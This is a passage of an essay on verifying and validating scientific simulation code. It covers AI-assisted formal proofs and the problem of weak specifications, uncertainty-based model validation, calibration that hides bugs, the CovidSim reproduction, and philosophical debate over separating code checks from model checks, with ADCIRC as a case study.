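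Numerical analysis is also still rare in formal mathematics. Fountoulakis and colleagues searched roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib, the main Lean library, and found 13 about rounding, conditioning, stability or the convergence of numerical methods. They found one numerical problem among the 7,091 in four widely used Lean benchmarks. Of the 12,523 public code repositories that mention Lean 4 or Mathlib and date from January 2024 or later, 479 also mention floating point, rounding error, numerical analysis or numerical linear algebra. Such proofs take much less work with AI, but few people have used it for them yet.

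VSCL fills part of this gap. But its bounds assume that nothing overflows or underflows, and a compiler may reorder the additions in a sum. Until someone can show that a real run meets a theorem's assumptions, the library is a reference for checking programs and does not prove any particular program correct.

### Cheap proofs of the wrong statement

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out that a program can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, which has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. When an AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, this omission may go unnoticed.

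The share of programs that pass a verifier can therefore be much higher than the share proved correct. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for generating Python programs via Dafny. On a standard set of simple programming tasks, the Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked properties such as termination but no general claim about the program's answer. The AI had not cheated, because the method's worked example has no postcondition either.

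Requiring a postcondition helps, but it isn't enough. Vempaty and colleagues built a second system that accepts a program only if its postcondition refers to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were right, the specifications those programs met were wrong or incomplete.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested the specifications directly in *Verus-SpecGym*. They gave AI agents 581 programming contest problems and asked them to write only a specification for each, not a program. They then turned each specification into runnable code and tested whether it accepted valid inputs and rejected invalid ones, and whether, for each valid input, it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. For example, if the task is to find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted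 list, a specification that accepts any place where the number occurs is too weak, and one that doesn't allow the answer "not found" is too strict.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for between 51% and 58%, and often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. These results are from May 2026, so current models may well do better. But progress on proofs doesn't guarantee equal progress on specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications of C programs for Frama-C, the tool used on the vibrating string. Frama-C accepted stronger models' specifications more often, but this improvement did not translate directly into specifications that matched the requirement.

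When Agarwal and colleagues had another AI check the specifications, it missed 26% of the faulty ones that their tests had caught. One difficulty is that showing the AI a requirement such as "sort a list" can bias its reading of the specification towards sorting. To avoid this, Amster and colleagues had one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. They tested the method on 362 Dafny specifications. Every program passed the verifier, but 182 of the specifications had been deliberately mismatched with their requirements. The method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected about 8% of the sound specifications. Its advantage over asking one model with the same guidance nearly disappeared when the strongest model did the judging.

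VSCL's developers use the same kind of blind translation in their more extensive reviews. One agent writes a statement in Lean, and other agents then check separately whether it implies the textbook's claim and whether the textbook's claim implies it. Another agent starts on the proof only after this review, and it can't alter the statement. But the reviewers judge whether the statements match rather than prove it, and Fountoulakis and colleagues acknowledge that separate reviewers can make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found the same weakness in separately written programs, and it may be worse if the reviewers are copies of one model.

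Attempting a proof can expose a false statement, because the attempt fails and someone looks for the reason. While formalising a survey of randomised algorithms for matrices, Fountoulakis and colleagues found that the survey had left out a step that one of its error bounds requires. A statement that is true but too weak can still be proved, usually more easily than the right one, so reviewers need to look hardest for missing requirements.

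A person has to decide what the program is for because, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) puts it, "the user's intent exists only in the user's head". The scientist no longer needs to write a proof in Lean, but still needs to understand the Lean statement being proved, or trust someone who does. Fountoulakis and colleagues have published the statements of their 35 theorems from the survey separately from the proofs, so that a specialist can compare each statement with the original without reading the proofs.

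Specifications are easier to get right in some parts of science than in others, and linear algebra is one of the best cases. Everyone agrees on what it means to solve Ax = b, published standards define the arithmetic, and established libraries provide answers for comparison. A short specification can serve thousands of users for decades, so it is worth having experts examine every line. A script that one economist writes to clean one data set has none of these advantages.

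### Exploratory research

Proofs that are easy to produce help when the code changes but its specification stays the same. If a team replaces a slow solver with a faster one, the program should still compute the same thing, so an agent can write a new proof for the old specification. In exploratory work, the question itself changes, so someone has to revise the specification and review it again. Under VSCL's rules, when a shared definition changes, reviewers must reconsider every statement whose meaning depends on it, even if Lean accepts all the rebuilt proofs.

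Imbert and Ardourel's conclusion that there is no single standard of verification therefore still holds, but for a somewhat different reason. In 2022, proofs were mainly for teams that could afford specialists. As agents take over the specialists' work, getting a proof depends more on whether a team can say exactly what its program should do, which money doesn't always help with.

For code that changes every week, it may make more sense to check each answer than to prove the program correct. Imbert and Ardourel thought that checks based on residuals might become more attractive than formal methods wherever differential equations are involved, because a program can run them automatically as it solves the problem. Fountoulakis and colleagues want to combine the two approaches by proving theorems about such checks. If x̂ is a computed solution of Ax = b, and B is any invertible matrix, then

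‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ(BA) · ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖ / ‖Bb‖.

When B is the identity matrix, this is the earlier bound on the error in terms of the residual. The bound is much sharper when B is close to the inverse of A, because BA is then close to the identity and its condition number κ(BA) is close to 1. For example, the earlier pair of nearly identical equations, x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001, had a small plain residual for the wrong answer x = 2, y = 0. If B is the exact inverse of A, the right-hand side of the new bound is 1, which means the error could be as large as 100%, and the actual error is 100%.

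A real checker would have only an approximate inverse and would have to allow for rounding in its own arithmetic. But the theorem applies to the answer regardless of which program produced it, so a scientist could keep rewriting the solver without needing a new proof.

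## What can agreement with observations establish about a model?

Only measurements can show whether the rod program's equation fits the real rod, but scientists have argued for decades about how much measurements prove. The best-known critique, *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994), argues that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system.

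### Why a good match is not proof

Their examples are mostly models of groundwater and the chemistry of rocks. These models mattered to the public because scientists were using them to assess whether Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste.

Oreskes and colleagues take verifying a claim to mean showing that it is true. This is possible only in a closed system such as arithmetic, where symbols have fixed meanings and nothing outside can interfere. They accept that an algorithm inside a model may be verifiable in this sense, but the model as a whole is open because it relies on facts about the world that people know only partly. A groundwater model, for example, needs the porosity and conductivity of the rock in every block of its grid. The blocks can be kilometres across, while measurements usually cover a much smaller volume. More drilling helps only up to a point, since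 closely spaced holes can change how water moves through the rock, and knowing the rock perfectly would require mining out the whole region.

If the model's water levels match the levels in the wells, the model could still be wrong, because a different model might give the same levels. Concluding from the match that the model is right is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, before geologists accepted plate tectonics, they knew that Africa and South America had similar animals. Continental drift would explain this, but land bridges between the continents seemed to explain it equally well.

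If the predicted water levels don't match the measured ones, something must be wrong, but it may be hard to tell what. The fault could be in the theory of groundwater flow or in any of the assumptions needed to apply it to this piece of rock.

Oreskes and colleagues concluded that observations can confirm a model to a degree but cannot prove it. A model gains support as it matches more observations, and more varied ones. They wanted modellers to describe the fit as good, fair or poor instead of calling a model "verified" or "validated".

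The logic is sound, but as Oreskes and colleagues say, it applies to every scientific theory, so it gives no special reason to distrust models. Their more specific evidence about forecasts comes from hydrologists who went back to old groundwater models, some of them supposedly validated, to check their predictions. In a review of five such studies, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some had misrepresented the system, and in other cases conditions had changed in ways the modellers didn't expect. Five studies is a small sample, and these models may not be typical, but they show that a model can match past observations well and still forecast badly.

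### Accuracy for a purpose

Most engineers who call a model "validated" mean only that it is accurate enough for its intended use. The National Academies' *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) expresses this as a tolerance around the model's prediction. A model known to be false, such as one that ignores a small heat loss, can therefore count as validated.

Much of the dispute is thus about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, noted that some ecologists called validation essential while others called it impossible. Both can be right if the first group means checking accuracy and the second means proving truth. But Oreskes and colleagues were attacking a view that some people did hold. Their paper quotes a US Department of Energy definition in which validation determines that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world", with no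 mention of the model's intended use or how much error is acceptable.

A team of engineers planning the tests for Yucca Mountain had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, in this case showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues replied that this leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Their reply shows that someone has to choose the purpose and the tolerance, because comparing the model with data can't determine either, but it doesn't undermine the engineers' definition.

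The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed the engineers' idea into an adequacy-for-purpose view of models. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, explains that evaluators can understand a model's quality as, among other things, how accurately it represents its target or how fit it is for a purpose. On the adequacy-for-purpose view, trying to confirm a model as a whole is usually a mistake, because its builders know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. Observations can instead confirm a hypothesis about what the model is good for, for example that forecasters who use a certain storm-surge model in their usual way will almost always predict correctly whether the sea will exceed a dangerous level in the next 48 hours.

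The view that a good match with observations supports only one use of a model improves on Oreskes and colleagues' account, because it requires separate evidence for each new use. People who took the match to confirm the whole model could come to trust all its outputs, including those that depend on its false assumptions.

The storm-surge hypothesis mentions the forecasters and their methods because a model's adequacy depends on them too. For example, if a simplification in the model magnifies errors in its starting data, the model could fail with one method of estimating those data and succeed with a better one.

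The most direct evidence that a model is adequate comes from trying it in a sample of the situations where people will use it, but this often isn't possible. For example, a model that predicts where radioactive material from a leaking nuclear reactor will go has to be tested before any leak happens. Scientists can test it on other materials released in other places, but success over flat ground gives only weak support if the reactor stands among hills. The way a model is built is also evidence. A climate model that treats the ocean as a motionless slab can't predict how ocean currents will change, however well it matches today's temperatures.

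One objection to the adequacy-for-purpose view is that it sets too high a standard. It is unclear, for instance, whether climate models are adequate for predicting changes over many decades to within a stated margin. Defenders reply that scientists can then choose a more modest purpose, such as finding out which changes are possible. Wallis (2026) raises a different problem in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, using an example from microbiome research. The people who produce a processed data set are often not the people who use it, which can keep adequacy for purpose from being a good standard for evaluation. The same difficulty probably affects simulation programs that developers release for anyone to use.

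### Measuring the model's error

In the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), usually called V&V 20, validation means assessing a model's error, which is separate from deciding whether that error is acceptable. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) explains that this assessment is made without regard to whether the result meets any requirement.

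Freitas (2010), in *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*, sets out the calculation. Let S be the simulated value and D the measured one. The comparison error is

E = S − D.

S differs from the true value because of errors in the model, in the numerical solution and in the inputs. D differs from it because of measurement error. When we subtract D from S, the unknown true value cancels and leaves

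E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D,

where each δ is one of these errors. We know E and want δ_model. Nobody knows the other three errors exactly, but it is possible to estimate how large they are likely to be. Each gets a standard uncertainty u, which is an estimate of the standard deviation of errors of that kind. If the errors are independent, they combine into a validation uncertainty,

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²),

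and the estimate of the model error is E ± u_val.

Suppose the program, now running on a fine grid, predicts 105 degrees for the middle of a new rod, where a thermometer reads 100. Refining the grid suggests a numerical uncertainty of 1 degree. The conductivity k is uncertain by about 2%, which makes the prediction uncertain by about 2 degrees. The thermometer reading is also uncertain by 2 degrees. The combined uncertainty is u_val = √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 degrees, so the model error is 5 ± 3 degrees, or between 2 and 8.

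At this point on the rod, the model looks accurate enough if the acceptable error is 10 degrees, but not if it is only 1 degree. The test can't establish whether the model meets a 5-degree limit.

The result also suggests what may be wrong with the model. Its predicted temperature is too high, and a term for heat lost through the sides would lower it. The standard's worked example, which models a tube with metal fins, makes the comparison twice. The second time, the model includes heat conduction across the joint between the fins and the tube.

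Now suppose k is uncertain by about 6%, so the input uncertainty is 6 degrees. Then u_val = √(1 + 36 + 4), or about 6.4 degrees.

| Uncertainty in k | u_val | E ± u_val | E ± 2u_val |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2% | 3 | 2 to 8 | −1 to 11 |
| About 6% | 6.4 | −1.4 to 11.4 | −7.8 to 17.8 |

With the less certain value of k, the range from −1.4 to 11.4 includes zero, so the test detects no model error, although the model could still be wrong by 11 degrees. The model and the measurement haven't changed. The test is easier to pass because the team knows less about the rod. A report that the simulation "agrees with experiment within the uncertainties" therefore means little unless it also gives the uncertainties.

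The last column matters because the range E ± u_val contains the model error only "with some unspecified degree of confidence", as Freitas puts it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the confidence is about 68%, and a 95% range has to be twice as wide. Even with the better value of k, the 95% range runs from −1 to 11. This includes zero, so the test has not shown at that level of confidence that the model has any error.

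The simple formula for u_val also fails when the simulation and the measurement share a source of error, and V&V 20 has separate procedures for such cases. In one of its examples, the "measured" heat flow into the wall of a duct carrying hot gas comes from a model that calculates it from other readings. Oreskes and colleagues had already made the same point about data in general, describing them as full of inferences.

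### Tuning a model and testing it

A team could calibrate the model instead of looking for missing physics. Raising k by 5% lowers the prediction from 105 to 100 and makes the comparison error zero. But the team can no longer use the reading to test the model, because they used it to tune k.

The calibrated model may match the temperature even where nobody took a reading. Suppose the true conductivity is 1 and the rod loses heat through its sides in proportion to its temperature. The correct equation is then −u″ + cu = f, where c measures the loss. With f(x) = 105π² sin(πx) and c = 0.05π², the temperature is 100 sin(πx). The calibrated model, with k = 1.05 and no side losses, has the same solution. Because the two agree at every point on the rod, readings from more thermometers would not show which is correct. Oreskes and colleagues call this problem non-uniqueness.

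Changing the experiment can help, but only if the right thing changes. The table gives the temperature in the middle of the rod.

| Experiment | Real rod | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 |
| Heater twice as strong | 200 | 200 |
| Rod twice as long, heating pattern stretched to fit | 350 | 400 |

The model perfectly passes the test with the stronger heater, whose data played no part in the calibration. But its prediction is still 50 degrees too high for the longer rod, where heat has further to travel to the ice and a larger share escapes through the sides. The test data must therefore be kept out of the calibration and also come from conditions that resemble the intended use in the ways that matter. ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) gives the example of a model meant for busy traffic, which needs data from rush hour rather than a quiet Sunday morning.

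It is also hard to keep test data separate from calibration data. Oreskes and colleagues describe how hydrologists commonly calibrate a model on one part of their data and check it against the other. The check usually fails, so the modellers adjust the parameters again, which makes the second part calibration data too. Oreskes and colleagues say that such a model has "forced empirical adequacy", meaning that it fits because the modellers kept adjusting it until it did. Held-out tests in machine learning can go wrong in the same way. Repeated tuning can also hide errors in the code.

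Engineers call the region spanned by the tested conditions the validation domain. According to NAFEMS's *Validation domain*, analysts run the model for untested cases inside this region and assume that its error will be similar to the error at nearby tested points. The assumption is reasonable if the physics changes little between those points, but it can fail if, for example, a smooth flow becomes turbulent between them.

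Points outside the region don't have tested points on every side for comparison. ASME limits the scope of V&V 20 to a specified variable at a specified validation point, under the conditions of the actual experiment. Some statistical methods do make predictions for unobserved conditions, using an estimate of the model discrepancy, which the National Academies define as the difference between model and reality that remains even at the best input settings. For the calibrated rod, the first two experiments would suggest a discrepancy of zero, which is wrong by 50 degrees for the third. Predictions beyond the tested conditions therefore depend on reasons to believe that the model includes everything that will matter there, and a good fit alone doesn't provide them.

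How much evidence a model needs depends partly on what could go wrong. ASME (2026) describes VVUQ 40, a related standard for medical devices. Under it, the credibility required depends on how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

### CovidSim

In March 2020, a group at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published Report 9, which used a program called CovidSim to predict the course of the COVID-19 epidemic. CovidSim simulates individual people, about 70 million of them for the UK, who meet at home, school, work and elsewhere. The report suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government did nothing. According to the University of Cambridge, people have cited this as one of the main reasons for the lockdown that soon followed.

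The group did not publish its code immediately. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reports that when other people saw the program, some software engineers called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess". Two separate questions were then open: whether anyone else could run the code and get the published results, and how far people could trust the predictions.

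*CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) describes a scheme for rerunning the programs behind research papers. A checker follows the authors' instructions and reports any problems to the authors instead of fixing them. Once the code runs, the checker compares its output with the paper and writes a certificate. This typically takes two to five hours, not counting the computer's running time.

Eglen ran a rewritten version of CovidSim and summarised the output with two scripts that Ferguson had supplied. The results were identical to those Ferguson's group had obtained from the same code, and most differed from the figures in Report 9 by less than 5%. CODECHECK (2020) published the certificate for this check on 29 May. Another team later used the original program to reproduce the report's results exactly on a cloud computing service, but could not do so on a Linux machine.

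Eglen's check showed that the results could be reproduced, contrary to the charge that nobody could do so. It did not review the epidemiology and, like any rerun, could not show whether the code was free of bugs or whether the epidemic would behave as the model predicted.

The team that reran the original program also studied how much the predictions depended on uncertain inputs. The current version of CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of which play no part in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial group, the researchers varied 60 of them and selected the 19 that mattered most. They gave each of the 19 a range of plausible values, based on data or expert opinion, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined social distancing, isolation of suspected cases, household quarantine, and the closure of schools and universities. This was the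 combination in Report 9 closest to what the UK did.

In the first scenario, each infected person initially infected an average of 2.4 others. Distancing and closures began when new intensive-care cases exceeded 60 a week and stopped when they fell below 15. Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths for this scenario, and the updated program predicted 9,500 with its standard inputs. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the 19 inputs, the average prediction was almost double the figure in Report 9, and unlikely outcomes reached five or six times that figure. In relative terms, the predictions varied about three times as much as the inputs. In the second scenario, which assumed faster spread and later restrictions, they varied about twice as much.

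Three inputs accounted for half or more of the variation in predicted deaths: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before suspected cases isolated themselves. The last two concern policy and behaviour, which were hard to know in March 2020.

Even these wide ranges did not cover what happened. The first scenario clearly predicted too few deaths. The second came closer, but the simulated epidemic took off too late in both. Uncertainty in the 19 inputs, within the limits the researchers chose for them, therefore cannot explain the whole mismatch. The rest must come from the model's structure or from settings they held fixed within each scenario, such as how fast the virus spread and when restrictions began.

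An independent replication, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), used the data available in March 2020. Its preprint, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, concluded that CovidSim would have given a good forecast if its users had assumed a higher initial rate of spread. This shows that the model can fit the epidemic. But choosing the rate after seeing the deaths is calibration, so the good fit doesn't validate the forecast of March 2020.

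Judging Report 9 only by its death counts would also be unfair. The report did not claim that its settings would match the coming months. It mainly argued that the country needed several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. An error of a factor of five might not matter for that argument, since five times 8,700 is still far below the half a million deaths projected if the UK did nothing, but it could matter a great deal for planning intensive-care beds. Nobody can check the half-million projection directly, because the UK did take measures.

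## Can the code be judged separately from the model?

When CovidSim predicted too few deaths, the cause could have been its model of how people meet, the input values chosen, or an undiscovered bug. No one could tell which from the death counts alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. An experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as how the measuring instruments work.

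When a simulation's prediction fails, the fault may also lie in the difference scheme, the grid or the program. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (Lenhard 2016, a draft of a paper published in 2018) gives the example of the Red Bull Formula 1 team, which had persistent engine trouble in spring 2014 after a partial software update. The team knew that the software was responsible but could not trace the trouble to any particular setting.

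The same problem affects predictions that succeed. Jebeile and Ardourel point out in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism* that a model may match the data because its adjustments cancel out its errors, as happened with the rod program after calibration on a coarse grid. Engineers can guard against this by verifying the program first. If they have already ruled out serious errors in the code and the numerical solution, a mismatch with good measurements must come from the model or its inputs. Philosophers disagree about how often scientists can rule out those errors first.

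### A bug that calibration hides

Suppose the heated rod has a true conductivity k of 1 and a temperature of 100 degrees in the middle, and the program has the earlier unit-conversion bug, which multiplies k by 1.01. The team doesn't know k, so it calibrates k on a fine grid against a thermometer in the middle of the rod. The program's temperatures depend only on the product 1.01 × k, and they match the thermometer reading when this product equals 1. Calibration therefore gives k = 1/1.01, or about 0.990.

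The program now prints the right temperature at every point on the rod. It will still do so if someone doubles the heater's strength or uses a longer rod of the same metal, because the bug and the error in k always cancel. No thermometer reading from such rods can reveal the bug. The fitted k doesn't look suspicious either if the handbook value is uncertain by 2%.

The error appears when someone uses the fitted k for another purpose. The heat flowing into the ice at each end is k times the slope of the temperature there. The true heat flow is 314.2, in the units used for the rod, but the fitted k gives 311.0, about 1% too low. A model that had passed every temperature test would therefore give a wrong prediction of how fast the ice melts. Adding up the heat would reveal the error, because the two ends together would appear to release 622.1 units while the heater supplies 628.3, and a rod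 at a steady temperature can't store the difference.

A manufactured-solution test would have found the bug before calibration, without any temperature measurements. If the team finds it after calibration and corrects the code but keeps the fitted k, the computed temperature in the middle rises from 100 to 101 degrees, so the corrected program fits the data worse than the faulty one did. The team can easily recalibrate one parameter, but if dozens were fitted while the bug was there, it may be hard to tell which ones had been compensating for it.

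### Why some philosophers say no

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argued in 2009 and 2010 that scientists seldom manage to verify a complex simulation before they compare it with the world. As Jebeile and Ardourel set out the argument, scientists can rarely prove that a program's output is close to the exact solution of the equations when the model is complex and nonlinear. Instead, they compare the output with known solutions for simple cases, other simulations, measurements and their physical expectations. In Winsberg's view, success in these comparisons mainly shows that the simulation as a whole is reliable enough for its purpose. It does not establish that the program solves its original equations, so he concludes that "simulation results are sanctioned all at once".

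Lenhard reaches a similar conclusion from the way scientists build simulations. Many important processes in a climate model, such as cloud formation, are too small for its grid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives a simplified example. In a grid box covering 100 square kilometres, average cloudiness tends to rise with average humidity, though the relation is not exact, so a model can include a parameter that links the two. Climate scientists call such a substitute for the missing detail a parameterisation.

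A cloud parameterisation typically has more than two dozen parameters, and most of them have no clear physical meaning, so nobody can measure them directly. Modellers instead calibrate, or "tune", them until the whole model reproduces observations such as the average cloud cover in the tropics. While tuning one parameter, they take the others as given, along with any errors elsewhere in the program. Over time, the errors, gaps and bugs in different parts of the model come to compensate for one another, as the bug and the fitted k did in the rod program.

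Lenhard's second reason is the kluge, a programmer's word for a clumsy repair that works. At one laboratory Lenhard visited, chemical engineers were simulating an absorption column, a large steel structure in which reactions take place. Their program used commercial software that had a reputation for poor quality and whose code they could not see. To get sensible results in known cases, they changed the code they had written around it. These changes had no theoretical justification, so someone who checked only the engineers' code might take them for mistakes. But removing them would make the whole simulation worse.

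According to Lenhard, a program can't get a cloud parameterisation right or wrong until the parameters have values. Since those values come from comparing the whole model with data, scientists can't finish verifying the model before they start that comparison. Lenhard regards this as a matter of degree and accepts that careful programmers could, in principle, keep kluges out. Julian Newman, whose view is discussed in *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018), puts more of the blame on poor software engineering and argues that errors are easier to find and correct in a well-structured program. Better engineering would probably remove many kluges, but even a well-written cloud parameterisation needs tuning.

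### The case for separate checks

Margaret Morrison replied to Winsberg in 2015 that verification is more systematic than he allows. Jebeile and Ardourel report that she pointed to established techniques for finding coding mistakes and estimating numerical errors, including manufactured solutions. She conceded that these techniques are not foolproof and that discretisation errors are especially hard to estimate.

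Jebeile and Ardourel strengthen this reply by appealing to consistency and stability, two properties that Boldo and colleagues proved for the vibrating string. Mathematicians can often establish both without measurements. A consistent linear difference scheme, such as the one for the rod or the string, converges to the exact solution if and only if it is stable, by a theorem named after Peter Lax. But Winsberg's claim was about complex, nonlinear models, which this theorem does not cover.

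Manufactured solutions answer Winsberg better because they also work for nonlinear equations, although they test only the code, not the run a scientist cares about. Winsberg's argument is therefore fairly convincing about solution verification for the most complex models, but much less convincing about code verification.

Jebeile and Ardourel also answer Lenhard. Scientists may go back and forth between the code and the data while tuning a model, but once they have settled on the parameter values, they can verify the program again using arguments that don't depend on the data. This works for the rod, because whether the code passes a manufactured-solution test doesn't depend on the value of k the team has fitted.

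The code can also be judged separately in one of Lenhard's own examples, density functional theory, which lets chemists calculate the properties of molecules without solving the full equations of quantum mechanics. The theory became useful in chemistry around 1990, when researchers began to use formulas with many adjustable parameters. Two programs that implement the same published formula and fitted values should give the same energy for the same molecule, apart from small numerical errors, so tuning does not by itself make the code inseparable from the model.

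The reply is weaker for climate models, because modellers tune the parameters inside a particular program on a particular grid. A finer grid would represent some of the motion that the parameters stood in for, so refining the grid changes the model as well as reducing discretisation error. An ordinary convergence test assumes that the equations stay the same. A 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Lenhard quotes, says that parameterisations "have to be understood in the context of their host models". Someone can still check that the code carries out the formulas as written, but this shows little about whether the tuned parameters are compensating for errors elsewhere.

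Beisbart (2019), in *Should Validation and Verification Be Separated Strictly?*, argues that verification and validation are different methods even though they depend on each other. In principle, scientists could validate a program without comparing its output with data, by validating the equations independently and then verifying that the program solves them. In most cases, though, they need the program to find out what the equations predict, so comparing its output with data tests both at once. Beisbart argues that drawing conclusions from this comparison requires some prior confidence in both the equations and the verification, so verification should come first. For example, the rod's matching temperatures were evidence for the fitted conductivity only if the program used k correctly.

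Beisbart's argument is compatible with much of what Winsberg says about practice. If scientists often move on to validation with poorly verified programs, their evidence is weaker than it could be, but it does not follow that verification and validation are the same check.

Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, offers two rules for keeping verification and validation separate. Scientists should not alter a verified model during validation, and they should simulate the same system with at least two different models. The first rule would stop a team from adding a kluge to improve the fit without verifying the program again. For the second, Pronskikh gives the example of particle accelerators, where physicists can simulate particle beams with two separate programs, MAD and Synergia. The programs make very different assumptions about the beam as a whole but are based on the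 same basic understanding of electromagnetism, so comparing them would not expose an error in that understanding.

### The storm-surge model

Jebeile and Ardourel's main example of judging code separately from the model in practice is ADCIRC, the program the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to simulate hurricane flooding. ADCIRC is complex and nonlinear, so a formal verification of it would be good evidence against Winsberg. But in *Formal methods and finite element analysis of hurricane storm surge*, Baugh and Altuntas (2018) describe verifying an extension to the program.

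ADCIRC covers the land and the seabed with a mesh of triangles. One mesh, which includes the western North Atlantic, the Caribbean and the Gulf of Mexico, has 1,224,714 triangles and 620,089 corner points. At each time step the program calculates the water's height, determines which points are wet, and then calculates the water's speed. A simulation can take a thousand or more processor-hours.

Engineers often want to repeat a simulation after a small local change, for example to study the effect of pumping water out of one area. Baugh and Altuntas's group wrote an extension that simulates only the region around the change, using conditions along the region's edge from an earlier full run. In a study based on Hurricane Gustav, this cut the processor time for a series of simulations from about 3,300 hours to 11. The extension is correct only if a partial run gives the same results inside the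 region as a full run.

The hardest part was deciding which points are wet. ADCIRC does this with rules applied in five stages. In one stage, a dry corner of a triangle becomes wet if the other two corners are wet and the water is flowing fast enough. A point on the edge of the region can therefore depend on triangles outside the region, which the partial run leaves out.

Baugh and Altuntas described the mesh and the rules in Alloy, a language with a tool that searches every case up to a chosen size for a counterexample. Their description left out the coordinates of the points and reduced the depth of the water to low, medium or high. They then used Alloy to try out different ways of treating the edge:

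- With no special treatment, partial and full runs disagreed even when there was only one triangle outside the region.
- Setting the edge points to their final states from the full run, but only at the end of the five stages, failed on a mesh of just two triangles.
- Imposing those final states during the two stages in which outside triangles matter produced no counterexamples. ADCIRC now uses this method.

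For the successful method, the search covered every mesh of up to five triangles and seven points. A second, more compact description allowed a search of meshes with up to eight triangles and ten points. Baugh and Altuntas argue that a faulty design would probably fail on a small mesh, as their earlier attempts had. This is plausible, since water can affect only nearby points in a single time step, but it isn't a proof for a mesh of 1.2 million triangles.

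The check left out much of ADCIRC. Baugh and Altuntas did not run Alloy on the large mesh or on the program's Fortran code, so the code could still contain mistakes in implementing the method. They relied on earlier work for the water heights and velocities in partial runs. The check also did not cover rounding, discretisation error or whether the equations describe real floods, although other researchers had analysed ADCIRC's numerical methods and compared its results with measurements from real storms.

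Baugh and Altuntas's check for "cut points", places where a single point holds two parts of the mesh together, covered only abstract meshes of at most six triangles. Imbert and Ardourel therefore overstate the result when they say that formal tools check that the large mesh is properly connected. Jebeile and Ardourel also overstate it when they say that Baugh and Altuntas verified that ADCIRC has no cut points.

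The case also gives some support to Lenhard. According to Baugh and Altuntas, the rules for wetting and drying developed "piecemeal over time" from the experience of users and developers, without a specification. Users had noticed that ADCIRC could treat a triangle as dry when all three corners were wet, and developers could not explain this without experiments. Alloy produced an example with only three triangles and four points, which showed how the rules led to this result.

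Alloy could not show whether the result was a mistake. The rule that caused it makes water build up before it flows on, which prevents a thin film from running endlessly down a steep slope. But the current rules can raise water levels artificially in marshes and tidal creeks, and one developer thought a triangle with three wet corners should always be wet. Since the rules had no separate specification, the developers could settle the question only by considering how real water behaves or what they wanted the model to do.

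The partial runs avoided this difficulty because the full run served as their specification. A partial run is correct if it reproduces the full run, even if the full run is wrong about the flood.

### Where separation works

Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that code can be judged separately from the model in some fields but not in others, and that this is most common in safety-critical work. Winsberg moved towards this view in a 2018 book, after engineers explained that they consider separate verification essential for simulations used to check the safety of nuclear weapons. Jebeile and Ardourel also expect separate verification to become more common as more modellers use formal methods. Their evidence includes the survey by Padilla and colleagues, which probably overstates how many modellers use such methods.

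Whether a program can be verified depends less on its importance than on whether someone can state what it should compute without referring to what it already does. For the rod, the equation provides such a statement before anyone writes code. A program's importance explains why someone would pay to verify it, but doesn't make verification possible. Climate models matter a great deal, for example, yet their tuned parts remain hard to verify separately.

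The answer can differ between parts of the same program. A climate model's dynamical core calculates the large-scale motion of the air from well-established physics, and scientists can test it against its equations. They can also test whether the code for a cloud parameterisation matches its written formulas, but its tuned values may depend on errors in the rest of the model.

Code may be hardest to judge separately from the model in simulations of individual people, such as CovidSim, which often have no governing equations apart from the rules in the program. Anzola argues that separate verification and validation do not match how researchers evaluate such social simulations in practice, and misrepresent how the conceptual model relates to the program. A team can still write the rules down before coding them, so that testers can check the program against them. If the program is the only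 complete description of the rules, testers can find crashes and inconsistencies but may be unable to tell an intended rule from a coding mistake.

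## What do verification and validation become when the model is learned?

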